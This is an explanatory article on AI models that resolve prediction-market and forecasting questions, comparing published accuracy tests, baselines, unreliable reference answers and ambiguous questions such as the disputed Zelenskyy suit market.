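# How AI Question Resolvers Fail When Evidence Is Ambiguous, Conflicting or Manipulated

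## What is an AI question resolver, and how does it reach an answer?

An AI question resolver is a language model that reads a question about the world, the rules attached to it and evidence from the web, then decides which of the listed answers is correct. The question may be whether it rained in Los Angeles on a certain day, who won an election, or whether a company's revenue passed some threshold. Prediction markets and forecasting researchers produce thousands of these questions, and resolving them by hand is slow. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report that careful manual resolution took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance, so their set of 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours.

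A question's wording usually leaves details open, such as whether drizzle counts as rain and whose rain gauge to use. Whoever writes the question therefore adds resolution criteria, which are written rules for what counts as each answer, by what date and according to which source. Often the criteria make one website, dataset or publisher (the named source) decisive. A resolver applies these rules, which is a narrower job than finding out what happened. If the named source records no precipitation on a day when it rained in half the city, the correct answer under the criteria is No.

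A forecaster and a resolver can answer the same question, but the forecaster gives a probability before the event and the resolver gives a verdict afterwards. Each verdict is right or wrong, whereas forecasts can be checked for calibration over many questions, by seeing whether events with a stated 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), a Yale thesis, therefore places resolution closer to fact verification, in which a system retrieves evidence for a claim and classifies the claim, than to forecasting. Gensyn, a company whose own market relies on AI verdicts, makes the same distinction in *Building Delphi*, which describes the model's job as "judging what's already happened, not predicting what's to come".

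This distinction is harder to maintain in a running system. A language model that finds no report of the outcome can still answer Yes or No based on what was likely beforehand or what it learned in training, and the verdict alone does not show how the model reached it. Kota guards against answers from memory by testing only on markets that closed on or after 1 May 2025, a date chosen to fall after the end of the models' training data, but no similar filter exists for guesses based on likelihood.

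### What depends on a verdict

Money is the most visible thing that depends on a resolver's answer. A prediction market sells contracts on future events. In the common binary design, a contract pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing if it does not, so traders can read a price of 65 cents as a probability of about 65%. Polymarket, one of the large platforms, handled over $33 billion in trades in 2025, according to Kota. Once a market closes, which contracts pay $1 depends only on the verdict. A program on a blockchain cannot look up outside information itself, so it needs a mechanism to supply the verdict, which developers in this field call an oracle.

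Verdicts are also used to score forecasters. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. Someone who gave 90% to an event that happened gets (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the resolver returns a false No, meaning a No verdict on an event that did happen under the resolution criteria, the same forecast scores 0.81, and a rival who gave the event 20% improves from 0.64 to 0.04. A flipped verdict shifts the gap between two forecasters' scores by twice the difference between their probabilities, so it distorts the comparison most on questions where they disagreed, which are the informative ones. Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, built their resolver to score forecasters, and the differences they were measuring are small. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 as a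 forecaster, against 0.149 for GPT-5.

A resolved question is also a labelled example, and anyone who trains a forecasting model on it treats the verdict as the right answer. A wrong verdict then has wider effects than a wrong payout, because the model can carry the error into its forecasts on other questions.

### Settlement without a model

Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, settles its markets in house. According to Kota, an operations team checks each outcome against sources fixed in advance, such as government statistics, league results or regulatory announcements, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. This process is quick and makes clear who is responsible for mistakes, but traders have to trust a single company. Kota also doubts that the process can handle the thousands of simultaneous markets that decentralised platforms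 support.

Polymarket uses an optimistic oracle from UMA, a blockchain protocol. This settlement process accepts a proposed answer unless someone pays a bond to dispute it. Someone first proposes an answer, such as "Yes, it rained", and posts a bond as collateral. A challenge window then opens, which can last from two hours to two days. If nobody objects, the proposal becomes the answer and the market pays out. No official examines the evidence in that case, so the process relies on someone with money at stake to notice a false proposal and challenge it.

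If someone posts a bond against the proposal, the claim can go to a vote of UMA token holders. They submit concealed votes and reveal them later, and a result follows within 48 to 96 hours. Each vote counts in proportion to the voter's tokens. Under the rule described in Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, the proposal fails if at least half of the token weight in the vote goes against it. Voters in the minority lose part of their stake. The majority's answer is treated as correct without any independent check, and critics have raised many objections to how the vote works in practice.

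Few proposals are disputed. Kota puts the share on UMA at about 1.5%. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, examined Polymarket's records in October 2025 and found 558 disputed events out of 140,582, or about 0.4%, though that total includes markets still open at the time. The disputed events carried about $972 million in trading volume. The records also show that a dispute can lead to a new proposal rather than an immediate resolution. A typical sequence of states is: proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved.

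### One question from start to payout

Gensyn's market documentation, *Create a Market*, includes a simple question, "Did it rain in Los Angeles on April 8, 2026?" The answer is Yes if the named source, the website Weather Underground, shows precipitation above 0, and No if it shows 0. Even these criteria can leave the answer unclear, for instance if the site lists several stations in the city and only one recorded rain.

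The resolver then creates a search query. Kota's system, which the rest of this example follows, puts the question into a fixed template that begins "What is the result of this question". Other systems first rewrite the question to make its dates explicit. If the query leaves out the date or place, the search will return pages about rain on other days or in other places.

The search engine (Exa, in Kota's case) returns up to ten sources. A filter removes any published more than one day after the market's resolution date, and the system combines the titles, URLs, publication dates and extracted highlights of the remaining sources into one bundle of evidence. The bundle may lack the page that matters, or contain one that somebody has altered or published to sway the verdict.

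Next, the model reads the bundle. Suppose it includes the Weather Underground entry for the day, which shows 0.02 inches of precipitation. The model has to find that figure, match it to the right city and date, and compare it with the threshold. It may mistake a forecast of rain for a record of rain, or the 7th for the 8th. Developers of these systems report confusion about time more often than any other weakness.

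Since 0.02 is more than 0, the verdict is Yes. The model also generates a confidence in that verdict, such as 95%, which can be high even when the verdict is wrong.

Kota gives the same bundle of evidence to three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, which answer independently. A majority vote counts each answer equally, while a confidence-weighted vote gives more influence to models that report greater certainty. If the weights simply add up, one Yes at 95% outvotes two Noes at 40% and 50%. In a second arrangement, the models read each other's answers and reasoning and may revise their own before a final answer. In both arrangements, models that have read the same misleading page can all make the same mistake, and their agreement then makes it seem more credible.

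The last step is settlement. In a market with one-dollar contracts, if the answer is Yes, each Yes contract pays one dollar and each No contract pays nothing. A person who enters the outcome by hand can enter the wrong one, and payments already made by a blockchain program are hard to reverse.

### Four systems, and whether they may decline

Unlike the rain question, many questions have no answer, because an event was cancelled or the named source stopped publishing. Some resolvers must still return one of the listed options, which is called a forced choice. Others allow abstention (refusing to pick because the evidence or the question does not support a choice) or annulment (ruling that the question is void and resolves to none of its options).

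FutureSearch's resolver can annul a question instead of answering Yes or No. Bosse and colleagues give each question to three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro, one of which has a different prompt from the other two. Each agent is a model that repeatedly reasons, searches the web, reads the results and decides what to look up next, rather than working from a fixed bundle of evidence like Kota's. When the three do not all agree, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 breaks the tie, which happened on 131 of the 1,499 questions. The tiebreaker made all five of the system's annulments; the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. Because the tiebreaker runs only after a disagreement, a question that should be annulled still gets a Yes or No if all three Gemini agents agree on one.

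Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchains, built a simpler system around a single model, GPT-4o. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes three modules. The first rewrites the market's question with explicit dates and context. The second searches through a service such as Perplexity or Gemini and collects the full text of the cited pages, whereas Kota's bundle holds only highlights. The third reasons over that text and picks the outcome. Chainlink mentions no way for the model to decline to answer. Declining would not have counted as correct in its test, which compared the model's answers with the outcomes of 1,660 Polymarket markets and required an exact match.

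On Delphi, Gensyn's market platform, the creator of a market writes the question, lists between 2 and 20 outcomes, names the data sources, chooses the model that will judge and writes its prompt. A cloud-hosted model such as Gemini 3 can look up the sources itself. A local model such as Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct has no internet access, so the creator fetches the data and pastes it in. The local run produces a receipt, which anyone can check by repeating the computation. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* acknowledges that if the creator enters the wrong oil price, the receipt will still check out, because it proves only that the model processed the data it was given, not that the data were true. According to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*, the company also claims that the model's weights are fixed when the creator selects it.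 Anyone can check this for a local model, but traders have to trust the provider of a cloud model.

Delphi's sample prompt for the rain question ends by requiring "a single Yes or No", so it does not give the model the option to decline. The manual procedure in Gensyn's *Settling a Market* also forces a choice, because the creator runs the prompt, pastes in the output and must select an outcome to continue. A creator could list "cannot be determined" as an outcome, but traders could then bet on it.

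The market itself can end without a winning outcome if the creator misses the settlement deadline, 24 hours after the close. Gensyn's documentation for its test network promises participants a refund in that case. Gaspar, in *Innovations in Prediction Markets*, an account of Delphi from the brokerage FalconX, writes that traders instead receive the value of their positions at the closing price. Someone who bought at 20 cents and saw the price close at 80 would get 20 cents under the first rule and 80 under the second. Gensyn's newer documentation is closer to Gaspar's account. In Gensyn's *On-Chain Methods*, traders liquidate their positions in "expired" and "failed" markets, which have no winning outcome. Gensyn's *Delphi SDK* adds that automated settlement is now the default and that the "failed" status was introduced with it. Neither document explains what makes a market fail, which could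 be a model declining to answer or only a technical fault.

UMA has its own resolver, the Optimistic Truth Bot. Kota puts its cost at about half a cent per resolution. His short description doesn't make clear whether the bot may decline a question.

Two proposals would give a model one part of the optimistic oracle and leave the rest to people. Wen and colleagues tested models in place of the token vote by asking them to settle disputed Polymarket questions using only the information available before the real vote ended. Gensyn would instead have the model give the first answer and keep the vote as a check on it. Voters would need a share α of the tokens, well above one half, to overturn the model. An attacker who wants the wrong outcome must therefore gather α of the vote when the model is right, but only 1 − α when it is wrong, because that is enough to block the correction. For a model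 with error rate ε, Gensyn measures the exposure as the larger of (1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα, which is smallest when the two are equal, at α = 1 − ε. If the model errs 5% of the time, the required supermajority would be 95%.

The derivation assumes that nobody with a bet on the outcome can influence the model's answer, and Gensyn leaves tampering with data sources for later work. Even if that assumption holds, under a 95% rule someone with just over 5% of the votes can stop a wrong first answer from being overturned.

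## How often are AI resolvers wrong?

Gensyn's supermajority example assumes a model that errs 5% of the time. Bosse and colleagues estimated almost exactly that rate for their own resolver, but the other published tests found higher error rates, from about 10% to almost 30% of questions, depending on the test and model. These rates can't be compared directly across tests because each test used its own questions, gave the models different evidence and scored them against a different reference answer (the answer treated as correct).

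| Study | Questions scored | Reference answer | Best result | Always answering No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | 100, drawn at random from 1,499 | One expert's ruling | about 95% | about 71% |
| Kota | 1,189 from Kalshi | Kalshi's settlement | 83.43% | 59% |
| Wen and colleagues | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | UMA's final resolution | 89.58% | unpublished |
| Chainlink | 1,660 Polymarket markets with over $100,000 in trades | Polymarket's settlement | 89.3% | unpublished |

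The last column shows what a program would score if it answered No to every question without reading anything.

### Four errors in 100 questions

Bosse and colleagues started from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. AI agents turned these into 14,073 draft questions about events due by the end of 2025, and other agents rated the drafts. To stay in the set, a question needed top ratings for quality and clarity, and a "very certainly yes" on whether an AI agent could resolve it. After the team removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained.

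The resolver answered all of them in January 2026, and an expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 by hand. The resolver was wrong on four. It answered Yes once where the correct answer was No, made the opposite mistake once, and gave a Yes or No to two questions that the expert annulled.

The published estimate is 4.9%, not 4%, because it comes from a Bayesian calculation rather than from dividing 4 errors by 100 questions. The calculation starts by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which is written as Beta(1, 1). After k errors in n questions, the distribution becomes Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), which has a mean of (k + 1)/(n + 2). With k = 4 and n = 100, the mean is 5/102, or 4.9%. This is the same as the error rate after adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct verdict to the sample. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, so the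 full set of 1,499 could plausibly contain between 24 and 147 wrong verdicts.

The questions were also easier than a typical market's, because an AI agent had judged each one resolvable by an AI agent, a filter that people who write market questions don't usually apply. The check also depends on a single expert, who worked with AI assistance. If the expert and the resolver both trusted the same faulty page, the comparison would count the resolver's wrong answer as correct.

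### From 93% on sports to 58% on companies

Kota took his questions from KalshiBench, a public collection of settled Kalshi markets. On their own, his three models scored 82.42% (DeepSeek V3), 82.34% (an OpenAI model) and 81.24% (Llama-3.3-70B). A majority vote of the three scored 82.93% and a confidence-weighted vote 83.43%. Letting the models debate lowered the score to 76.11%.

The best voting method beat the best single model by about one percentage point, or 12 questions. Kota calls this gain statistically significant, but he reports no test that compares a vote with a single model. His tests compare the voting methods with each other and with debate.

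The set's 1,189 questions also come from only 703 markets, because Kalshi splits a market such as "Which company will IPO in 2026?" into one Yes/No question per company. Of these markets, 486 appear more than once, and each must appear exactly twice for the totals to add up. When Kota kept one question per market, independent voting was 81.9% accurate, with a 95% interval from 78.9% to 84.6%. The scores of all three single models and both votes fall inside that interval.

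A more basic problem with the OpenAI result is that the model is called GPT-5 Nano in the methods section but GPT-4o in the results tables. The two models were released more than a year apart, and the thesis doesn't explain the discrepancy, so readers can't tell which one scored 82.34% or which one contributed to the votes.

Accuracy varies much more between subjects than between models. The table gives the accuracy of the confidence-weighted vote in each category with at least 20 questions.

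| Category | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 93.3% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% |
| World | 29 | 86.2% |
| Mentions | 52 | 80.8% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% |
| Climate and weather | 27 | 70.4% |
| Economics | 21 | 66.7% |
| Crypto | 59 | 66.1% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% |

Some of these figures are rough. For Companies, 29 of 50 answers were right, which gives a 95% interval of about 44% to 71%. But the gap between sports (269 questions) and politics (311 questions) is too wide to be explained by chance.

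Chainlink found a similar pattern with its GPT-4o system, which scored 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. A game has a clear end and one official score, which many outlets report. The system had more trouble with questions that required counting or ordering events over time, such as whether Elon Musk tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. News articles seldom contain such counts, so the model has to find every tweet and check its date. Kota suggests that his sports score was lower because Kalshi's questions are harder, covering season-long and conditional outcomes as well as single games.

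Because accuracy differs so much by subject, the mix of questions can change a resolver's overall accuracy by several percentage points. With Chainlink's accuracy in each category, a set split evenly between sports and politics would give 92%, while a set with one-tenth sports and the rest politics would give about 86%. The mix also varies across actual question sets. Sports makes up 23% of Kota's questions and 31.5% of the disputed Polymarket events that Wen and colleagues collected. In the set from Bosse and colleagues, regulation is the largest topic, at 22.5%, and a combined sports and politics category makes up 6.5%.

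### What the models could look up

On cryptocurrency questions, the retrieval method probably matters more than the choice of model. Whether Bitcoin was above $80,000 on a given day depends on one price at one time, which a price service can supply immediately. As Kota points out, a general web search may return commentary, forecasts or prices from neighbouring days. His models read short highlights from up to ten search results and got 66.1% of crypto questions right, while Chainlink's model read whole pages and got 85.0%. UMA's bot, which writes a small program to fetch prices and scores directly from a data provider, reached 99.3% on sports and asset prices combined. The questions also differed, so retrieval may not account for the whole gap.

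The same model can also score very differently on different tests. GPT-4o scored 89.3% on Chainlink's high-volume markets and 78.38% on Wen and colleagues' disputed markets. It scored 82.34% on Kota's markets, if his tables name the model correctly.

Later information can also distort a test. The model may have seen the outcome in its training data, or its search may return pages that did not exist when the market had to settle. A resolver that reads an article about how the market settled can copy the answer, but in actual use it would have to decide before anyone wrote that article.

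Kota guards against both with his two date filters, one on markets and one on search results. Chainlink describes no such precautions. It picked markets with over $100,000 in trades, which tend to get a lot of coverage, so some of its correct answers may come from memory or later reports. Wen and colleagues told their models to search only for information from before UMA's decision, but an instruction can't stop a search engine from returning newer pages. It also can't remove what a model learned in training, which matters for the older markets in their set.

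In the test by Bosse and colleagues, the resolver searched the live web in January 2026, at least two weeks after the last questions closed. There was less risk of it copying a settlement, because the questions were newly generated and had no official verdict. The delay still helped, because it gave late reports and official statistics time to appear. The same resolver would have less evidence in a market that must pay out within hours.

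### When the reference answer is in doubt

Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that later reached a final resolution. Each model answered every question three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's final resolution on 232 markets (89.58%), Qwen Max on 231 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 228, differences too small to rank the three. GPT-4o matched on 203, and its web search version on only 185 (71.43%). Yet the search version gave the same answer in all three runs on 86% of the markets, compared with 64% for GPT-4o, so getting the same answer repeatedly is weak evidence that it is right.

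All of these figures measure agreement with UMA. That may be close enough to accuracy for most markets, but in these markets someone put up money to dispute a proposed answer. Wen and colleagues describe a market with over $200 million in trades on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. UMA resolved the market as No. A test of agreement would count a model as wrong if it called the outfit a suit, as some traders did.

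a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* describes a similar problem with a market on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Official information pointed to one answer and a consensus of credible reporting could point to the other. However such a market settles, the settlement is a poor test of a resolver, because it mostly records which reading of the rules prevailed.

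An unreliable reference can distort a resolver's score. Suppose the resolver is right with probability a, the reference is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. On a Yes/No question they agree with probability ar + (1 − a)(1 − r), because two wrong answers also match. A perfect resolver would score only r. If the reference is right 90% of the time, a resolver with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%. If the errors are not independent, the score can instead be too high. A resolver that repeats the platform's verdicts, including the wrong ones, would score 100%.

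Most disputes are less dramatic than the one over the suit. In *Recent Improvements to UMA's Optimistic Oracle*, UMA reports that more than 80% of disputes are about timing, meaning that someone proposed an answer before the outcome was known. Such a market often has an easy answer a few days later. The typical record that Wen and colleagues give fits this pattern, since a second proposal followed the dispute and seems to have gone through unchallenged. These cases create a different difficulty, because the reference answer may never have gone to a token vote.

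If the 80% figure holds for the 259 markets Wen and colleagues studied, only about 52 involved a real disagreement over the answer. DeepSeek V3.1 failed to match UMA on 27 markets. It could have matched UMA on every market where the only problem was an early proposal and still have missed about half of the contested ones. Wen and colleagues don't report agreement by type of dispute, so their 89.58% agreement rate is weak evidence of how a model would do on the cases that most need a judge.

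The reference answers in the other tests also have weaknesses. According to Polymarket, its prediction markets settle through UMA's optimistic oracle, so most of the reference answers in Chainlink's test are presumably proposals that nobody disputed. With more than $100,000 at stake, traders had good reason to look for mistakes, but no one checked the answers independently for the test. Kota uses the rulings of Kalshi's operations team as its reference answers, so if that team made a mistake, a resolver that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

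The test by Bosse and colleagues used an expert's rulings, and the expert could declare a question void. This makes it stricter than Kota's test, where every question has a Yes or No answer. Without the three questions the expert declared void, two errors remain in 97, or about 2%.

### UMA's figures for its own bot

Kota gives two accuracies for UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot, about 90% in his introduction and about 78% in his review of earlier work. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives 75%. The UMA post that Kota cites, *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (2025), describes how the bot works but gives no accuracy.

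The numbers come from an earlier post, *UMA's AI Experiment* (UMA, 2025), which reports that the bot had processed more than 3,000 markets with a running accuracy of about 78% across all types. The summary at the top of the post gives "upwards of 90% accuracy", which probably explains the discrepancy in the thesis. *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (UMA, 2025), published later the same month, repeats the 78% figure and adds that an earlier prototype was only about 60% accurate.

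UMA's own overall figure of 78% doesn't measure the same thing as the scores in the other tests, because its bot can answer Yes, No, 50-50 or Too Early. Leaving out early and evenly split cases raises its accuracy to 95%. UMA attributes the gap to the bot's caution, which suggests that many of its misses were markets where it held back while the human proposal went through. If this explains the whole gap, the bot held back on about 18% of markets (0.78/0.95 is roughly 0.82). On markets about whether or how often a speaker will use a particular word, it was right 72% of the time, even without the early cases.

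The bot's answers also depend partly on the people it is meant to match. According to UMA, it starts work only after a human has proposed an answer, which suggests that the outcome is already known. One of its components then compares the bot's answer with the market price and flags the answer as unsafe if traders give the opposite outcome a probability of 85% or more. If an answer is flagged, the bot searches again with new instructions, and after four failed attempts it returns Too Early. Many answers that contradict the traders therefore never count as a wrong Yes or No. This is a sensible precaution in a working system, but it means that the 95% figure partly reflects the traders' judgment.

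UMA compares the bot with a human record of 98.2%, which is the share of proposals that nobody disputed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* presents this figure as the accuracy of human answers, but it includes wrong proposals that no one noticed and can leave out proposals that were right but early. UMA also says that its voters "always converge on the truth" when a dispute reaches them, but offers no outside check of that claim.

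The rules for proposers provide another human benchmark. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes a first list of 37 approved addresses, which included users with more than 20 proposals and over 95% accuracy. That figure is a minimum for experienced volunteers, so it is weak evidence of the average proposer's accuracy. Accuracy was presumably also measured against UMA's own settlements here.

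### The score for always answering No

These percentages look less impressive next to a program that always answers No, because questions about future events tend to resolve No. If a platform splits a market with ten candidates into ten separate questions, nine of the answers are No. Many other questions are about whether an institution will do something by a deadline, and Bosse and colleagues found that plans announced by large institutions almost never happened within three months. They put the share of Yes outcomes on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, at about 30%.

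In Kota's set, 701 of the 1,189 answers are No, so a program that always answers No would be wrong on 41% of questions. The confidence-weighted vote was wrong on 16.6%, which is about 60% fewer errors. Bosse and colleagues' resolver returned No on 1,058 of 1,499 questions. If those verdicts are broadly right, the same program would be wrong on about 29% of these questions, and the resolver's error rate of 4.9% is about 83% lower. This second baseline is less certain because it uses the resolver's own verdicts in place of known outcomes.

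On company questions, one of the weak categories, the best vote in Kota's test was right 58% of the time, one point below the score for always answering No across the whole set. Kota doesn't give the split of Yes and No within each category, but if company questions lean towards No as much as the rest, three models and a web search did no better on them than always answering No.

On a lopsided set, overall accuracy can also hide which kind of error a resolver makes. The confidence-weighted vote was wrong on 197 questions, which gives an accuracy of 83.43% whichever way it erred. If every error was a false No, the system missed 40% of the 488 events that happened, but if every error was a false Yes, it missed none. That difference would matter a great deal to traders and forecasters. The sample checked by Bosse and colleagues contains one error in each direction, which is too few to reveal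 a tendency.

### No accuracy tests on 2026 models

All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published accuracy test of a resolver that runs on a model released in 2026. Even *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, published in June, relies on the Chainlink and UMA results when it discusses resolvers' accuracy.

The nearest substitute is a study by the company Lenz, which measured how often five recent systems, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, disagreed with one another about real-world claims. None of the claims had a human-labelled answer, so the study can't show which system was right when they disagreed, or whether all five were wrong when they agreed.

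Newer models may well make fewer mistakes. In the test by Wen and colleagues, which used the same markets for every model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 did about ten points better than the older GPT-4o. But a better model won't necessarily score higher on disputed markets. Once a model is wrong less often than the reference answers, most of its apparent errors will be cases where the reference is wrong, and only a separate check of the evidence could distinguish these from the model's real mistakes.

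## What happens when the question is ambiguous or has no valid answer?

A model can know exactly what happened and still have no good way to choose an answer, because the question's wording supports two answers or no listed answer fits. Checking the evidence more carefully doesn't help in these cases. Even careful question writers miss these defects. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 3.9% of their generated questions should be annulled, and they put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus, where people write the questions, at about 8%.

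### Four kinds of defect

Some questions depend on an undefined term. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for users of the company's forecasting tool, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" The robotaxi company could "expand" by issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger. These events could be months apart, so on the closing date the answer could be Yes under one meaning and No under the other two. Adding a condition to the rules sometimes just introduces another ambiguous term. The Wall Street Journal describes a Polymarket contract on whether the livestreamer Clavicular would announce that he and his partner were expecting a child. He did announce it, but the rules required a "credible" announcement, and UMA ruled that his was credible although critics said it wasn't.

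A title can also differ from the rules beneath it. The rules of the market on President Zelenskyy's clothes, as copied on Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, required a photo or video of him in a suit to be both taken and released between 22 May and 30 June 2025. If he had worn a suit only on 10 May, the answer to the title's question would have been Yes, but the correct verdict would have been No. The same would be true if he had worn one only on 29 June and no picture had come out until 2 July. Since the rules take precedence, such a question has a correct answer, but a resolver that works from the title can miss it. Kota's search query, for instance, includes the question but not the criteria.

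A third defect is a false premise. Bosse and colleagues found that models were prone to writing questions with false premises when they didn't search the web first. For example, one question was whether a space mission would happen by the end of 2025, although the mission had already been rescheduled for 2026.

Finally, the answer options may overlap or omit what happened. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, a study of arbitrage on Polymarket by Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, mentions the market on the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess. The organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market allowed only one winner.

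### Why a forced choice can have no correct output

Saguillo and colleagues define when a market's list of outcomes is valid, and the chess market doesn't meet their definition. For a market with n outcomes, let cᵢ be 1 if outcome i is true and 0 if it is false. The list is valid if c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ = 1 whatever happens, which means exactly one outcome is true. A forced-choice resolver needs a valid list because it must return exactly one outcome. With two champions, the sum is 2, and the resolver rejects a true outcome whichever player it picks. If the list omits what happened, the sum is 0 and every verdict is false. The resolver may already have the correct value of every cᵢ, so more searching won't help.

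If the list is split into separate Yes/No questions, the resolver can answer Yes for both Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi. The problem remains for a market whose terms allow only one set of contracts to pay out.

A false premise can make the sum 0 too. Suppose a question asks whether a mission will launch before 1 December or on or after that date. If the space agency cancels the mission, neither option is true. A plain Yes/No question is less prone to this problem. If the mission doesn't fly by the end of 2025, No is literally correct, and many rules guarantee this with a clause such as "otherwise, this market will resolve to No". The space mission question from Bosse and colleagues therefore has a valid answer, but it is nearly worthless because anyone who checks the launch schedule can forecast it.

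Yes/No questions run into more trouble when the premise concerns the named source. If the question is whether an agency's figure will exceed 4%, and the agency doesn't publish that figure, there is nothing to compare with 4%. Two of the three questions that the expert annulled in the test by Bosse and colleagues were of this type. Their criteria relied on sources that did not publish the required data, so they were defective from the day a model wrote them. (The third failed because a US government shutdown halted data collection.)

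The resolver annulled one of those three, and only five of the full 1,499. At the estimated rate of 3.9%, it should have annulled about 58, or about 16 at the low end of the 95% interval (1.1%). Bosse and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a bias in Gemini 3 Pro, which tends to take Google's search snippets at face value without checking whether the criteria allow the source. In effect, the model answers a similar question for which it can find evidence.

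Kota's models had no such option. Their prompt required YES or NO and included the instruction "If evidence is ambiguous, use your best judgment". A model could flag a defective question only in its written reasoning. FutureSearch advises users to look there, because reasoning spent on what a question means is a sign of loose criteria. This check takes little effort, but someone has to do it before any money is paid out.

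### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

An undefined term leaves a resolver with too many defensible answers. The suit market's rules, for example, named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the resolution source but did not define "suit", so readers had to decide for themselves what counted as one.

The dispute was mainly about Zelenskyy's outfit at the NATO summit on 24 June 2025. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview*, part of a community-written history of the market, he had worn the same outfit in Berlin on 28 May. People disagreed about what the outfit was. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* reports that the jacket and trousers appeared to be cut from the same fabric, but according to Wen and colleagues, some traders objected that he wasn't wearing a matching set, or a tie.

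The literal case for Yes is that a matching jacket and trousers are a suit in ordinary English. The rules don't mention a tie or a particular cut, and cameras recorded Zelenskyy in the outfit within the market's dates. Polymarket Guide notes that several headlines called the outfit a suit. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reports that a community-run Polymarket account posted "President Zelenskyy in a suit last night". The chatbot Grok's answer also supported Yes, according to the news report *Polymarket Embroiled in $160M Controversy Over Whether Zelensky Wore a Suit*.

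But a reporter who writes "suit" may not be judging the tailoring, so several headlines that use the word don't necessarily show a consensus. In CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky ‘suit’ market*, the menswear writer Derek Guy says he would call the outfit a suit in an article because that is the shortest description, though he recognises that most people wouldn't consider it one. A resolver that counts headlines would treat each use of this shorthand as further evidence that the outfit was a suit.

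The reading by purpose starts from why the market existed. When a reporter in the Oval Office asked Zelenskyy in February 2025 why he wasn't wearing a suit, he said he would wear one after the war. Polymarket Guide therefore describes betting on the suit as "essentially a leveraged bet on peace". On this reading, the question was whether he would give up his wartime clothes for a conventional suit, like the one he wore on television the night before the 2022 invasion. The jacket he wore at the NATO summit doesn't qualify, so the answer is No.

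This reading also has problems. The rules mention neither the war nor the 2022 suit, so a trader who relied on them had no warning. If the market had been a bet on peace, the answer would have been No even if Zelenskyy had worn a pinstripe suit and tie while the fighting continued, and no version of the rules supports that outcome. His original remark is also less clear than it seems in English. Polymarket Guide points out that the Ukrainian word he used, *костюм*, can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit.

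UMA's token holders voted three times and rejected Yes each time, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. "No Suit Yet" received 92.74% of the vote on the 25 June proposal and 93.76% on the 30 June proposal, and No received 93.25% in the 4 July dispute. The market settled on 8 July.

The voters could also choose answers that the market did not offer, including "not yet" and an even split. On 25 June, five days remained, so even someone certain that the outfit wasn't a suit couldn't correctly answer No, because Zelenskyy might have worn one the next day. A resolver limited to Yes and No would have had no correct output that day, even though No became available a week later.

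### Was a truce with Lebanon a ceasefire with Hezbollah?

In April 2026, Israel agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government. Traders on Polymarket had bet on whether there would be a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, the armed group it was fighting in Lebanon. One of them, Garrick Wilhelm, had put $567 on No because he thought Hezbollah would never agree to a deal. The Wall Street Journal reports that he read the rules carefully and concluded that the truce didn't count.

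He has a good argument based on the rules. As copied on Accrue's *Israel x Hezbollah ceasefire by...?*, they count only a halt in the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah that is "publicly announced and mutually agreed", and exclude informal understandings and unilateral pauses. If Hezbollah only held its fire while two governments signed an agreement, a literal reader can call that an informal understanding and answer No.

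Under the same rules, resolution normally depends on official statements from the Israeli government and Hezbollah, but "a wide consensus of credible media reporting" that the parties have reached an official ceasefire agreement is also enough for a Yes. The dispute is over how to read this clause. It may only offer another way to prove that the two sides agreed, which reports of a deal with Lebanon would not do. It could also let the press decide what counts as a ceasefire between them, so that Hezbollah never had to announce anything.

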